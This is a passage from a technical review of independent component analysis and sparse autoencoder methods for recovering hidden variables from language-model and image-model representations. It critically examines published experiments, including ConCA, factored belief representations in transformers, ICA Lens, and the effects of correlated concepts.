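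Even if a representation is exactly a linear mixture of log-posteriors, it doesn't determine the individual concepts. Many choices of the mixing matrix A fit any linear mixture equally well, and if there are more concepts than coordinates, even knowing A isn't enough to recover the concepts.

Liu and colleagues use sparsity to choose among the solutions, assuming that only a few concepts are active in any context. Their method, sparse ConCA, resembles a sparse autoencoder, a common neural-network form of sparse dictionary learning. An encoder matrix and a normalisation layer turn the representation into a long list of outputs, and a decoder matrix reconstructs the representation from them. Ordinary sparse autoencoders use a penalty to push the outputs towards zero. In ConCA, the outputs correspond to log-posteriors, so an output of zero would mean that the concept is certainly present. ConCA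 therefore applies the penalty to the exponentials of the outputs, which correspond to probabilities. In practice, it replaces the exponential with smoother functions, such as log(1 + eᵘ), to keep training stable.

The researchers trained 32,768 outputs on the last hidden layer of each language model, using 200 million tokens of text. The largest Pythia model they used has 2,560 coordinates in that layer. If all 32,768 log-posteriors were independent, weighted sums of those coordinates could explain at most 8% of their variance on average.

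For the main test, they trained a supervised probe to estimate the log-odds of each of the 27 concepts. They then matched each concept to one output and averaged the correlations. The table compares two ConCA variants, which differ in the normalisation layer, with the best of three sparse autoencoders.

| Model | ConCA, layer normalisation | ConCA, batch normalisation | Best sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
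| Pythia 70M | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

ConCA is better on every model with layer normalisation, but its advantage nearly disappears with batch normalisation, even though the penalty still applies to approximate probabilities. The normalisation layer may therefore explain more of the gain than the theory of log-posteriors. In another comparison, on Pythia 70M, a true exponential gave a correlation of 0.70 and the smoother substitute gave 0.73, even after the researchers limited the range of the representation to keep the exponential stable.

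Choosing the best match also inflates the correlations for concepts with few examples. One of the 27 concepts, the change from a pronoun to its possessive, has only four word pairs, or eight words. With 32,768 outputs to choose from, the best correlation would be about 0.97 even if the outputs were random.

A simulation with five known binary concepts avoids some of these problems. In that simulation, the correlation was 0.81 for ConCA and 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder. The network had 10 coordinates, fewer than the 32 that the 2025 theorem requires for five binary concepts, yet linear probes identified the concepts with 92% accuracy. The researchers also trained classifiers on each method's outputs for 113 text classification tasks with few labelled examples. ConCA often scored higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did better on nearly all of eight tasks in which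 the test data differed from the training data.

### Independent variables with dependent beliefs

ICA would assume independence instead of sparsity. Since its input is the representation, which stores beliefs about the hidden variables, those beliefs must be independent, and they may not be even when the variables are. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 1/2 and, independently, the curtains are open with probability 1/2. The room is bright if the lamp is on or the curtains are open, and a text reveals only whether the room is bright. If it is bright, the probability is 2/3 that the lamp is on and 2/3 that the curtains are open. If it is dark, both probabilities are zero. The two beliefs are always equal, so no method can separate them.

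ICA therefore also requires that, across contexts, the belief about one variable is independent of the belief about another. This holds if the variables are independent and each context consists of independent parts that each bear on a single variable. A novel that describes the lamp in one sentence and the curtains in another might come close. The next example shows why the clarity of the two descriptions must also be unrelated.

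### Weak evidence looks Gaussian

Let s be +1 if the lamp is on and −1 if it is off, with equal probability, and let ℓ be the log-odds that it is on, given the context. Suppose ℓ is Gaussian with mean m when the lamp is on and −m when it is off, and has variance 2m in both cases. Many weak clues lead to roughly this distribution, because the log-odds from separate clues add up. The variance has to be 2m for ℓ to be a correct belief. Comparing the two Gaussian densities at ℓ gives log-odds of

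[(ℓ + m)² − (ℓ − m)²] / 4m = ℓ.

The log-odds are the sum of the two-valued variable ms and Gaussian noise, so their total variance is m² + 2m. Only ms contributes to the excess kurtosis, which is

−2m⁴/(m² + 2m)² = −2m²/(m + 2)².

The last column of the table gives the number of contexts at which the kurtosis is twice its sampling error for Gaussian data.

| m | Correct guesses about the lamp | Excess kurtosis | Contexts needed |
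|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62% | −0.02 | 350,000 |
| 2 | 84% | −0.5 | 380 |
| 8 | 98% | −1.28 | 60 |

When the evidence is strong, the log-odds form two clusters that ICA can find easily. As the evidence weakens, the clusters merge into an almost Gaussian shape, even though the lamp's state is as far from Gaussian as a variable can be. If two beliefs are both this weak, ICA has almost no non-Gaussian structure to separate them by.

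Mixing weak and strong evidence can be worse than having weak evidence alone. Suppose the lamp and the curtains are two independent binary variables. Half of the texts are vague about both, with m = 0.2, and half are clear about both, with m = 8. Within each group, the two log-odds are independent. Over all the texts, they are still uncorrelated, but their squares have a correlation of 0.41, because a confident belief about the lamp suggests that the text is clear, and therefore that the belief about the curtains is also confident.

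The excess kurtosis is then 0.40 for each log-odds alone and 1.67 for their sum or difference. A search for the largest absolute kurtosis would therefore return the sum and the difference, which mix the two log-odds as much as possible. Running ICA on only the clear texts would recover the individual log-odds. The clarity of the text plays the same role here as volume does in the recording where two sources grow louder in the same segments.

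### Separate beliefs in trained transformers

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether a network keeps a separate belief about each of several hidden processes. They ran five processes in parallel. Three were copies of Mess3, which emits one of three symbols at each step and has three hidden states, so a belief about it is a point in a triangle. The other two were copies of the Bloch Walk, which emits one of four symbols. A single simulated quantum bit can generate the Bloch Walk, but no ordinary process with finitely many hidden states can, and the beliefs about it lie in a disc.

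Each combination of the five symbols was a single token, giving 432 tokens. The network received only arbitrary token numbers, with nothing to indicate that five processes produced them.

The representation could store beliefs about the five processes jointly or separately. Each process has three possible hidden states, so a joint belief consists of 3⁵ = 243 probabilities, which need only 242 dimensions because they sum to 1. Separate beliefs need two dimensions per process, or 10 in total. If the processes are independent given the context, the separate beliefs lose no information, because multiplying them together gives the joint belief.

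After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the representation, close to the prediction for separate beliefs. A joint code would have needed 135. The result held for networks with 480 coordinates, more than enough for the joint code.

To find the dimensions belonging to one process, the researchers varied its symbols while holding the symbols of the other four processes fixed, then ran principal component analysis on the resulting representations. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they overlapped only slightly. The two leading directions of each process were nearly perpendicular to those of the others.

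The softmax may explain why the network used slightly more than 10 dimensions. To predict the next token exactly, the network needs two log-odds for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process, or 12 in total. Shai and colleagues found that the Bloch Walk processes spread over more dimensions than the two they had predicted.

In a second experiment, the processes formed a chain, in which the symbols emitted by earlier processes changed how later processes moved between states. Because each token reveals all five symbols, the hidden states remain independent given the context. The network again used about 10 dimensions.

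In a third experiment, the researchers replaced a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones, which breaks this independence. If a token contains an unlikely symbol for one process, the whole token is more likely to be random, so its other four symbols are weaker evidence about their own processes. Keeping a separate belief about each process therefore loses information. At every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the representation still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It then stayed near that size when there was little noise, but slowly expanded when there was more.

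The researchers interpret this as a built-in preference for separate beliefs, even when this makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Training may instead find separate beliefs first only because they account for most of the early improvement in prediction. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads tokens one at a time, showed the same effect more weakly. One with 64 coordinates used about 16 dimensions.

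### What ICA could add

Both of the paper's methods for finding the subspaces require knowledge of the hidden processes. One regenerates the data while varying a single process, and the other regresses the representation on the true beliefs. Neither method can be used on ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues call for unsupervised methods. Independent subspace analysis is a natural candidate. It would suit the first experiment well because each belief depends only on the symbols of its own process, so the five beliefs are independent across contexts of the same length.

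The beliefs are also far enough from Gaussian for ICA to work. With the paper's settings, the possible beliefs about a Mess3 process after one token are the corners of an equilateral triangle, with an excess kurtosis of −1.5 in every direction. After two tokens, there are nine possible beliefs, with an excess kurtosis of −0.8. But ICA can give misleading results on very short contexts. After one token, the four possible beliefs about a Bloch Walk form a square, which ICA would split into two independent binary variables.

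Pooling contexts of different lengths makes the beliefs somewhat dependent, because they all start out uncertain and become more certain as the context grows. The effect is small for Mess3, where the variance of each probability is 0.036 after one token and 0.044 after two. It could be much larger in a novel, where evidence about the characters and the setting accumulates over many pages.

The chain is a harder case. Its representation is just as neatly divided into subspaces, but a symbol from an early process affects the beliefs about that process and about later ones. Shai and colleagues point out that hidden states can be independent given each context without being independent over all contexts. ICA needs independence over all contexts, so it could fail on a network that separates the processes perfectly. Whitening can also make perpendicular subspaces no longer perpendicular if the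 beliefs in them are correlated.

The choice of layer matters too. In the process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, an observer who knows the random bit is next expects a 0 with probability 1/2. So does an observer who thinks the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to be next. The two beliefs imply different futures but the same next-token probabilities, so the final layer doesn't have to distinguish them. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* mentions other experiments in which the beliefs were spread over earlier layers and poorly represented in the last. Recovering complete beliefs may therefore require running ICA on earlier layers, where the softmax argument for a linear mixture no longer applies.

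## What happened when ICA was run on trained networks

Researchers have run ICA on networks trained on simulated data or on pictures with known factors, and on large pretrained models. Nobody has a full list of the hidden variables behind ordinary text or photographs of cells, so with the pretrained models researchers can check only whether separately trained networks agree or whether ICA's outputs are useful for some task.

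### Predicting several labels at once

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) tried the two-step method on ordinary supervised learning in *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning*. They called it ERM-ICA, after empirical risk minimisation, the standard practice of training a network to minimise its average error on the training data. They trained a network to predict several labels from each observation, with a linear map from the representation to the labels as its last step. They then whitened the representation and ran linear ICA on it.

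In their model, the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and each label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. In the table scene, two people might rate every picture, one giving 2s₁ + 3s₂ on average and the other 2s₁ + s₂. The network with the lowest squared error predicts these averages, because it can't predict the noise. If Γ is the matrix of the raters' weights and Θ is the network's last linear map, then Θh = Γs. When both matrices are invertible,

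h = Θ⁻¹Γs,

which is a linear mixture that ICA can separate. Running ICA on the ratings themselves would be less reliable, because they contain noise, and the standard methods for noisy ICA require that noise to be Gaussian.

The theorem requires as many labels as hidden variables, because the network has to store only what the labels depend on. Ahuja and colleagues also prove that a single label can be enough if training forces the outputs to be independent. That proof makes strong assumptions about the distributions and doesn't cover running ICA after training.

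This setting suits ICA better than the time-contrastive learning setting in one respect. The hidden variables here are independent over the whole dataset and become dependent only once a label is known. In time-contrastive learning, pooling time segments can make them dependent.

The experiments used 16, 24 or 50 hidden variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A random invertible network turned them into observations, and the researchers trained another network on 5,000 examples. The number of labels was 50%, 75% or 100% of the number of hidden variables. The researchers compared the raw representation, its principal components and the ICA outputs.

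When the labels were numbers, ICA recovered the individual variables much better than the other two methods, even with half as many labels as variables. The theorem doesn't explain success with so few labels. When the labels were yes-or-no answers, the gains were smaller, and they disappeared with 24 variables and 12 labels, and with 50 variables. Ahuja and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where the classifiers didn't reach the best possible predictions.

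These tests compare ICA's results with the true variables, but in a simulated world that favours ICA. Fair binary variables are far from Gaussian, so ICA finds them easily. They are also the simplest categorical variables, and each needs only one dimension, so the researchers could score recovery by the average matched correlation, as *DSReg* does. This score wouldn't work for a variable with three categories, because the correlation would depend on how the categories are numbered.

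The score can be misleading even for numerical variables. Two outputs that mix two variables as thoroughly as possible, such as (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₂ − s₁)/√2, still score 0.71. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) shows that specific conditions on the data and the encoder must hold for the standard metrics to measure the kind of recovery guaranteed by identifiability theory.

### Plain autoencoders on pictures with known factors

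Nelson and colleagues tested ICA on autoencoders trained on four image collections: Shapes3D, Falcor3D (a rendered living room), Isaac3D (a rendered kitchen) and MPI3D (photographs of a real robotics set-up). Each collection includes the recorded values of the few factors that were varied to make its images, such as the colour or position of an object.

The autoencoders had no special penalty for separating the factors. The only setting that the researchers varied was weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits how much the decoder can stretch distances. They then ran FastICA on the representations and scored the outputs with three metrics:

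- **Modularity** measures how far each output encodes only one factor.
- **Explicitness** measures how much the outputs together reveal about each factor.
- **Compactness** measures how far each factor is encoded in only one output.

Suppose a network has four outputs, two that follow the object's position and two that follow the lamp's brightness. It is perfectly modular because no output mixes the two factors, but its compactness is low. A user could still move the object without changing the lamp's brightness by adjusting both position outputs together. Nelson and colleagues consider compactness the least important of the three.

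The table gives the modularity scores. The β-VAE and β-TCVAE are variational autoencoders with added penalties that encourage separate or independent coordinates.

| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MPI3D | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Falcor3D | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isaac3D | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
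| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On three of the four datasets, a rotation found without labels made the outputs of a plain autoencoder at least as modular as those of networks designed to produce modular outputs. The researchers knew the true factors, so this is evidence that the rotated outputs correspond to them.

On MPI3D, ICA made almost no difference. β-TCVAE scored 0.07 higher, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of the ICA score, which was 0.12 over three runs. Explicitness had a standard error of 0.28, which implies that at least one of the three autoencoders retained very little readable information about the factors, a problem ICA can't fix.

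ICA's rotation neither adds nor removes information, so it can't explain the apparent rise in average explicitness from 0.76 to 0.83. Most of the rise comes from MPI3D, where the main comparison gives 0.40 without ICA and 0.66 with it. The paper's more detailed results give 0.66 for both.

Average compactness was 0.40 with ICA, up from 0.25 without it but below the 0.55 of β-VAE and the 0.59 of β-TCVAE. Some shortfall would be expected even if ICA recovered the factors perfectly. One factor in Shapes3D is the object's shape, which has four categories and can take up three dimensions in an additive code. Several others are hues, which run in a circle, so a linear code needs at least two dimensions for each. An independent subspace for shape or hue can have perfect modularity, but it lowers compactness. Nelson and colleagues report only averages over all the factors, so their results don't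 show how well ICA recovered the categorical ones.

The number of coordinates may matter too. Following earlier work, the researchers gave each network twice as many coordinates as there were factors, which left some coordinates inactive. Whitening would have amplified the noise in the inactive coordinates, so they skipped it and used FastICA only to rotate the representation. They judged this safe because the active coordinates affected the images by similar amounts. However, FastICA's update formula assumes whitened data, so the test didn't exactly follow the procedure in their theorems.

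The scores are also best-case figures. The researchers chose the weight decay and the stopping point that gave the highest modularity, which they could calculate only because they knew the true factors. The competing methods had the same advantage, so the comparison is still reasonable, but a user without labels should expect lower scores.

Two other methods, both using autoencoders that restrict the representation to a limited set of values, did better than ICA. QLAE, which restricts each coordinate separately, had an average modularity of 0.76, and VQ-VAE, trained with weight decay, had 0.69. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but they list these two methods separately, in an appendix.

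### Agreement between separately trained models

For pretrained models, Nelson and colleagues measured whether ICA brings two separately trained networks into agreement. They passed the same inputs through both networks and compared the representations in four ways:

- They matched each coordinate of one network to a coordinate of the other, allowing sign flips.
- They ran ICA on each network separately and then matched the outputs in the same way.
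- They used the paired representations to fit the best rotation or reflection, with one overall change of scale.
- They used the pairs to fit the best linear map of any kind.

The table shows the average distance remaining between paired representations, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two representations. Pythia-160M is a small language model, and ResNet-18 is an image classifier. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of an image. In one of the two masked autoencoder pairs, the networks differed in size.

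| Pair | Matching only | ICA | Fitted rotation | Fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair A | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, pair B | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

For pair A, the fitted rotation reduced the error by 0.088 and ICA reduced it by 0.052, or 59% as much. ICA's reduction was 25% of the fitted rotation's for Pythia, 38% for pair B and 40% for ResNet-18. ICA chose its directions without using the pairs, although the final matching did use them.

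The masked autoencoders only partly fit the theory, which predicts that two such networks differ by roughly a rotation. In both pairs, the best rotation left more than twice as much error as a general linear map, so the networks also stretched some directions differently. Whitening should remove this difference, but ICA still did worse than the best rotation.

The linear theorem applies most directly to Pythia and ResNet-18, because the researchers used the layer just before the output. But the Pythia and ResNet-18 pairs had the largest errors after fitting a linear map. Nelson and colleagues call the linear alignment of the language models excellent, though the masked autoencoders aligned much better by this measure.

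They also calculated all these errors on the networks' training data, so agreement on new inputs could be lower. The test provides evidence that different runs agree with each other, but it doesn't show whether their results match the actual hidden variables.

### A cell-microscopy model

OpenPhenom is a large masked autoencoder trained on photographs of stained human cells. Some of the photographs show cells in which biologists had disrupted one gene with a CRISPR guide, a molecule that directs an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The cells grow on many plates, and differences in staining, equipment or handling make the plates look different in ways unrelated to the gene, called batch effects. A classifier can rely on batch effects instead of biological differences and then fail on a new plate.

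Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA helps a classifier tell disrupted cells from untreated ones on plates not used in training. They fitted the whitening and ICA steps on about 222,000 image patches, one from each photograph. The classifier was a collection of decision trees, each of which compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold.

A tree-based classifier depends on the choice of axes. If only the object's position matters, one threshold on the position coordinate is enough. A 45-degree rotation preserves all the information, but the boundary then runs diagonally, and the trees need many small steps to approximate it.

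Whitening and ICA rescale the representation's directions and choose new axes. To separate these effects, the researchers also whitened the representation and then rotated it at random as a control. Each score below is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen disrupted sample above a randomly chosen untreated one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Gene | Original | Whitened | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
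|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA scores highest for all six genes. It beats the random rotation by 0.03 on average, and this difference must come from the axes, since the two versions contain the same information at the same scale. The whitened version, whose axes are the principal components, accounts for about half of the difference. ICA adds another 0.015 on average, with the largest gain for EIF3H (0.025) and a gain of only 0.004 for PLK1, where the standard error of each score is 0.002.

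The control also shows that rescaling alone does little to help. With random axes, the whitened representation performed slightly worse than the original for HCK and clearly worse for PLK1.

The researchers next checked whether ICA gathers the useful information into fewer outputs. They compared a classifier that used the most important quarter of the outputs with one that used the rest. The first scored 16% higher than the second on the original representation, 29% higher after a random rotation, 33% higher after whitening and 39% higher after ICA. For example, if the top quarter scored 0.70 after ICA, the rest would score about 0.504, barely better than guessing.

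Nelson and colleagues present measurements that support the claim that ICA makes the effect of a disrupted gene easier to detect on new plates. They also conclude that ICA disentangles biological variation from batch effects, but they didn't measure how well each output predicts the plate. That would show whether some outputs carry mainly batch effects and others mainly biology, and without it the experiment is evidence only that ICA is useful. The only categorical variable they scored was the label "disrupted" or "untreated", and the trees predicted it from many outputs at once.

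Two details affect how far the result generalises. The whitening and ICA steps used patches from every photograph, including those on the test plates, though without using their labels. A laboratory with a new plate would have to apply a transformation fitted on older ones. The paper also gives two accounts of the test. The main text describes training on 80% of the plates and testing on the other 20%, but the appendix describes training on one plate and testing on all the others.

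### Language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They used the residual stream, the vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. For each layer, they collected a million of these vectors from ordinary text. They also ran ICA on the models' embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens before any layer adds context.

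Earlier researchers had used ICA mainly as a baseline for sparse autoencoders, with a standard implementation of FastICA. Liu and Han found that this implementation often fails on language models, for two reasons. A few tokens have extremely long vectors, which distort the whitening. FastICA also normally stops only when every direction has converged, so a handful of directions that keep oscillating can make the whole run fail.

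They made three changes. They divided each vector by its length before centring and whitening. They accepted a run if 95% of its directions had settled, and marked the others as unstable. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of directions and tried again.

On GPT-2 Small, the standard procedure succeeded on only 2 of 12 layers. Dividing by length raised the number to 8, and the 95% rule raised it to 10. Halving the number of directions works on the remaining layers, but an output can then be a mixture of several hidden variables.

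Convergence is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. With the normalised vectors and the strict stopping rule, FastICA converged on 9 layers when given 1,000 vectors and on 8 when given a million. GPT-2 Small's vectors have 768 coordinates, so with 1,000 vectors ICA can easily find directions that single out one token by chance.

Dividing each vector by its length also weakens the link to the theory of linear recovery. If a vector is a linear mixture of hidden variables, dividing it by its length divides every variable by a number that changes from token to token, so the result is generally no longer a linear mixture of the original variables. Liu and Han justify the step by its practical results, and they test whether the directions are understandable and useful.

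To test whether people can understand the directions, annotators examined 50 drawn at random from each model. For each direction, they looked at the texts that produced the strongest responses, proposed a label and checked it with new sentences. For example, one direction in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.4 in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 in the same sentence with "when" in place of "after".

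Of the 150 directions, 142 received a label, 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert checked those 127 labels and found 121 fully supported and 6 partly supported. The audit did not include random directions or features from sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether ICA's directions are easier to label than others.

More than a third of the labelled directions mainly track a particular word. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a direction needs before it responds. Directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for extreme kurtosis therefore tends to favour narrow patterns, such as single words and short phrases, over broad features of a text.

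The comparison with sparse autoencoders used two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark. The first, sparse probing, selects a few features that best distinguish one class of texts, such as world news, and trains a linear classifier on those features alone. ICA was competitive with publicly available sparse autoencoders on all three models, and consistently better than principal components. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat sparse autoencoders restricted to smaller dictionaries. ICA used far fewer directions than the full autoencoders and didn't require training another neural network.

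The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the features most associated with a class. If the features are good, removing them disrupts the classifier for that class but not the classifiers for other classes. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of features, but its advantage faded as the number grew.

According to the project page for *ICA Lens*, removing 500 features takes away a much larger share of ICA's small set. GPT-2 Small has at most 768 ICA directions. The benchmark counts the positive and negative sides of each direction separately, which gives 1,536 features, so removing 500 eliminates about a third. Liu and Han caution that this test can be sensitive to the benchmark's settings.

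Both tests measure usefulness. News topic is a single categorical variable, but the benchmark scores each topic separately against all the others. It doesn't check whether the outputs for different topics form one block that is independent of everything else, as independent subspace analysis would require. Like the ConCA tests with supervised probes, the benchmark relies on labels that people chose in advance, which may not match the hidden variables that generated the text.

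Liu and Han also compared the ICA directions with sparse-autoencoder features. For most ICA directions, the closest feature was only moderately similar. The direction for "after" had a cosine similarity of 0.44 with its closest feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet on the text that most strongly activated the ICA direction, that feature was the most active in the autoencoder's dictionary. Other ICA directions had no close counterpart. One that responds to water had a similarity of 0.10 with its closest feature, which was inactive on the text that most strongly activated the direction.

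## Hidden variables that are not independent

ICA requires the hidden variables to be independent in the data it analyses. Two quantities that can vary separately in the world can still be dependent in a dataset because of how it was collected.

### Where dependence comes from

Variables that don't affect each other can still be correlated in the data if they share a cause. *C-Disentanglement* (2023) describes this for the colour, shape and size of objects. For example, suppose half the photographs of a table were taken in the evening and half during the day. In the evening, the lamp is bright with probability 0.9, and the object on the table is a cup rather than a book with probability 0.9. During the day, both probabilities are 0.1. The lamp and the object are independent at each time of day, but across all the photographs the correlation between a bright lamp and a cup is 0.64.

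Selecting data can make hidden variables dependent even when they have no common cause. Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or right of a table, and a lamp is independently dim or bright with equal probability. The left side is in shadow, so a researcher deletes the images in which the object is on the left and the lamp is dim. In the remaining images, the lamp is always bright when the object is on the left. The correlation between position and brightness is −0.5, with right and bright coded as +1.

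When an agent collects the data, its sampling policy can also make the hidden variables dependent. Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that spends more time near a goal as it learns to reach it, so its position becomes correlated with the goal's position. In the related case of the simulated robot arm that Klindt and colleagues studied, linear recovery was good under random sampling but poor under a goal-directed controller.

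Dependence between hidden variables doesn't always harm the first step of two-step recovery. The softmax proofs don't assume independence, so a network can store an exactly linear mixture of correlated variables. Other training methods are more vulnerable because they may merge correlated factors, which no rotation can then separate. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) warns that a system trained on such data may combine two factors into a single "size" factor.

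### The limit that whitening imposes

Whitening makes ICA's outputs uncorrelated, so they can't all equal hidden variables that are correlated. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, worked out how close the outputs can get to such variables.

Let s be a vector of standardised variables with correlation matrix P. Any uncorrelated, unit-variance outputs that keep all the information have the form y = QP^(−1/2)s, where Q is orthogonal. Their correlations with the original variables form the matrix QP^(1/2), and the sum of its diagonal entries measures the total match. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of P, this sum is

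√θ₁ c₁ + … + √θ_n c_n,

where the θ_i are the eigenvalues of P and the c_i are diagonal entries of an orthogonal matrix. No such entry exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when Q is the identity. For two variables with correlation r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r, and the best average match is

(√(1 + r) + √(1 − r))/2.

This is 0.97 at r = 0.5 and 0.89 at r = 0.8.

Despite these high scores, the outputs don't control the variables separately. At r = 0.8, raising the first of the best outputs by one unit raises the first variable by 0.89 standard deviations and the second by 0.45. Labels wouldn't remove the conflict either. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) points out that even full supervision can't place correlated factors in independent subspaces.

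### Why ICA can do worse

ICA chooses Q to make the outputs non-Gaussian, and the result may be far from the best match. In the evening example, if "bright" and "cup" are coded as +1 and "dim" and "book" as −1, the difference between the two variables is zero in 82% of the photographs. Rescaled to unit variance, the difference has an excess kurtosis of 2.56, compared with −2 for each variable alone. A search for the largest absolute excess kurtosis therefore selects the difference, which leaves the sum as the other output. The average match is then 0.66, below the bound of 0.94 for r = 0.64.

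The search makes this mistake for two fair binary variables whenever their correlation is above 0.6. At a correlation of 0.5, it can find one variable exactly. The second output is then the other variable minus the part that the first variable predicts, and the average match is 0.93.

In the selection example, ICA fails for a different reason. It could easily recover the hidden variables from the full set of images, but deleting a quarter of them leaves three equally likely combinations, which whitening places at the corners of an equilateral triangle. A single variable with three equally likely categories has the same shape, and ICA returns outputs at an arbitrary angle for it. ICA therefore cannot identify the original variables, and the average match between its outputs and those variables could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.97.

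ICA can also fail when variables are uncorrelated but dependent in other ways. In *Beyond independent component analysis*, Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) simulated two uncorrelated variables and increased a parameter α from 0, where the variables were independent, to 1. They mixed the variables with a rotation and gave FastICA and two other ICA methods a million samples each. All three methods recovered the variables when α was small. From α = 0.6, they instead found a rotation whose outputs were closer to independent than the true variables were.

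### An experiment with correlated concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how correlations between known concepts affect methods for interpreting language models. The paper didn't test ICA, but it compared methods meant to solve the same problem.

They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar that controlled four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (three values) and domain (four values, such as news and science). They then made one pair of values, such as "science" and "positive", occur together more often, varying the correlation from 0 to 1. The test set of 1,007 sentences had no such correlations.

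The researchers passed the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, and compared supervised linear probes with four types of sparse autoencoder:

- ReLU autoencoders, the simplest type
- Top-K autoencoders, which keep only the largest outputs for each input
- SpADE autoencoders, whose outputs depend on distances between vectors
- sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), trained on differences between the representations of two sentences.

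For each concept value, they found the output that correlated with it most strongly, then averaged these correlations over all the concepts. Probes scored highest up to a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. Probe and SpADE scores stayed steady up to 0.5 and then fell, while SSAE scores stayed steady up to 1. This is fairly encouraging for users with moderately correlated data. However, only one pair of values was correlated at a time, so the average over all four concepts changes little even if the scores for that pair fall.

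The researchers then tested whether changing an output could control a concept's value. They set the output that best matched a concept value to five times its maximum and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. Selectivity is the size of the intended change divided by the total size of the changes to other concepts. The table shows averages.

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
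|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the unintended changes typically added up to more than the intended one. The other concepts have seven to nine values in total, depending on the target, so a selectivity of 0.25 means each value changed about half as much as the target, on average. Yet most outputs had appeared to track a single concept when the researchers measured only correlations.

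Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently reduce selectivity, so correlated data can't be the main reason for the poor control. Interactions between outputs can't explain it either, because the effect of changing two outputs together almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects. Mueller and colleagues conclude that correlational scores are not enough to establish selective control. The same caution applies to the matched correlations used to score ICA.

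### Replacing independence with a weaker condition

Two variables are mean independent if knowing either one doesn't change the average of the other, though it may change the spread. For example, two voices that grow louder and softer together are dependent, but they are mean independent if each signal averages zero at every volume. Mean independence fails if a photographer dims the lamp when the object nears either edge, because knowing the object's position then changes the average brightness, even though knowing the brightness doesn't change the average position.

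Ribot and colleagues prove that Comon's result extends to pairwise mean independent variables if their distribution is sufficiently general. They also prove that the assumption cannot be relaxed further in this direction, because if even one of the pairwise conditions is missing, the cumulants of any given order generally fit more than one mixing matrix.

The weaker condition has three costs. First, it still implies zero correlation, so it doesn't help with the cup and the lamp.

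Second, mean independence can allow wrong answers that full independence would exclude. Under this weaker condition, methods that use fourth-order cumulants need all the variables to have different excess kurtosis. Two fair, independent binary variables have the same excess kurtosis, and their sum and difference are also mean independent. Mean independence therefore can't distinguish the original variables from their sum and difference, which is the worst possible mixture, although ordinary ICA can.

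The third drawback is the amount of computation. In simulations, the number of random starts needed to find the right rotation grew roughly as 10^(n−2) for n variables, or about 1,000 starts for five. A representation with 768 coordinates is far too large for this method, and it also has about 15 billion distinct fourth-order cumulants to estimate.

### Grouping or conditioning

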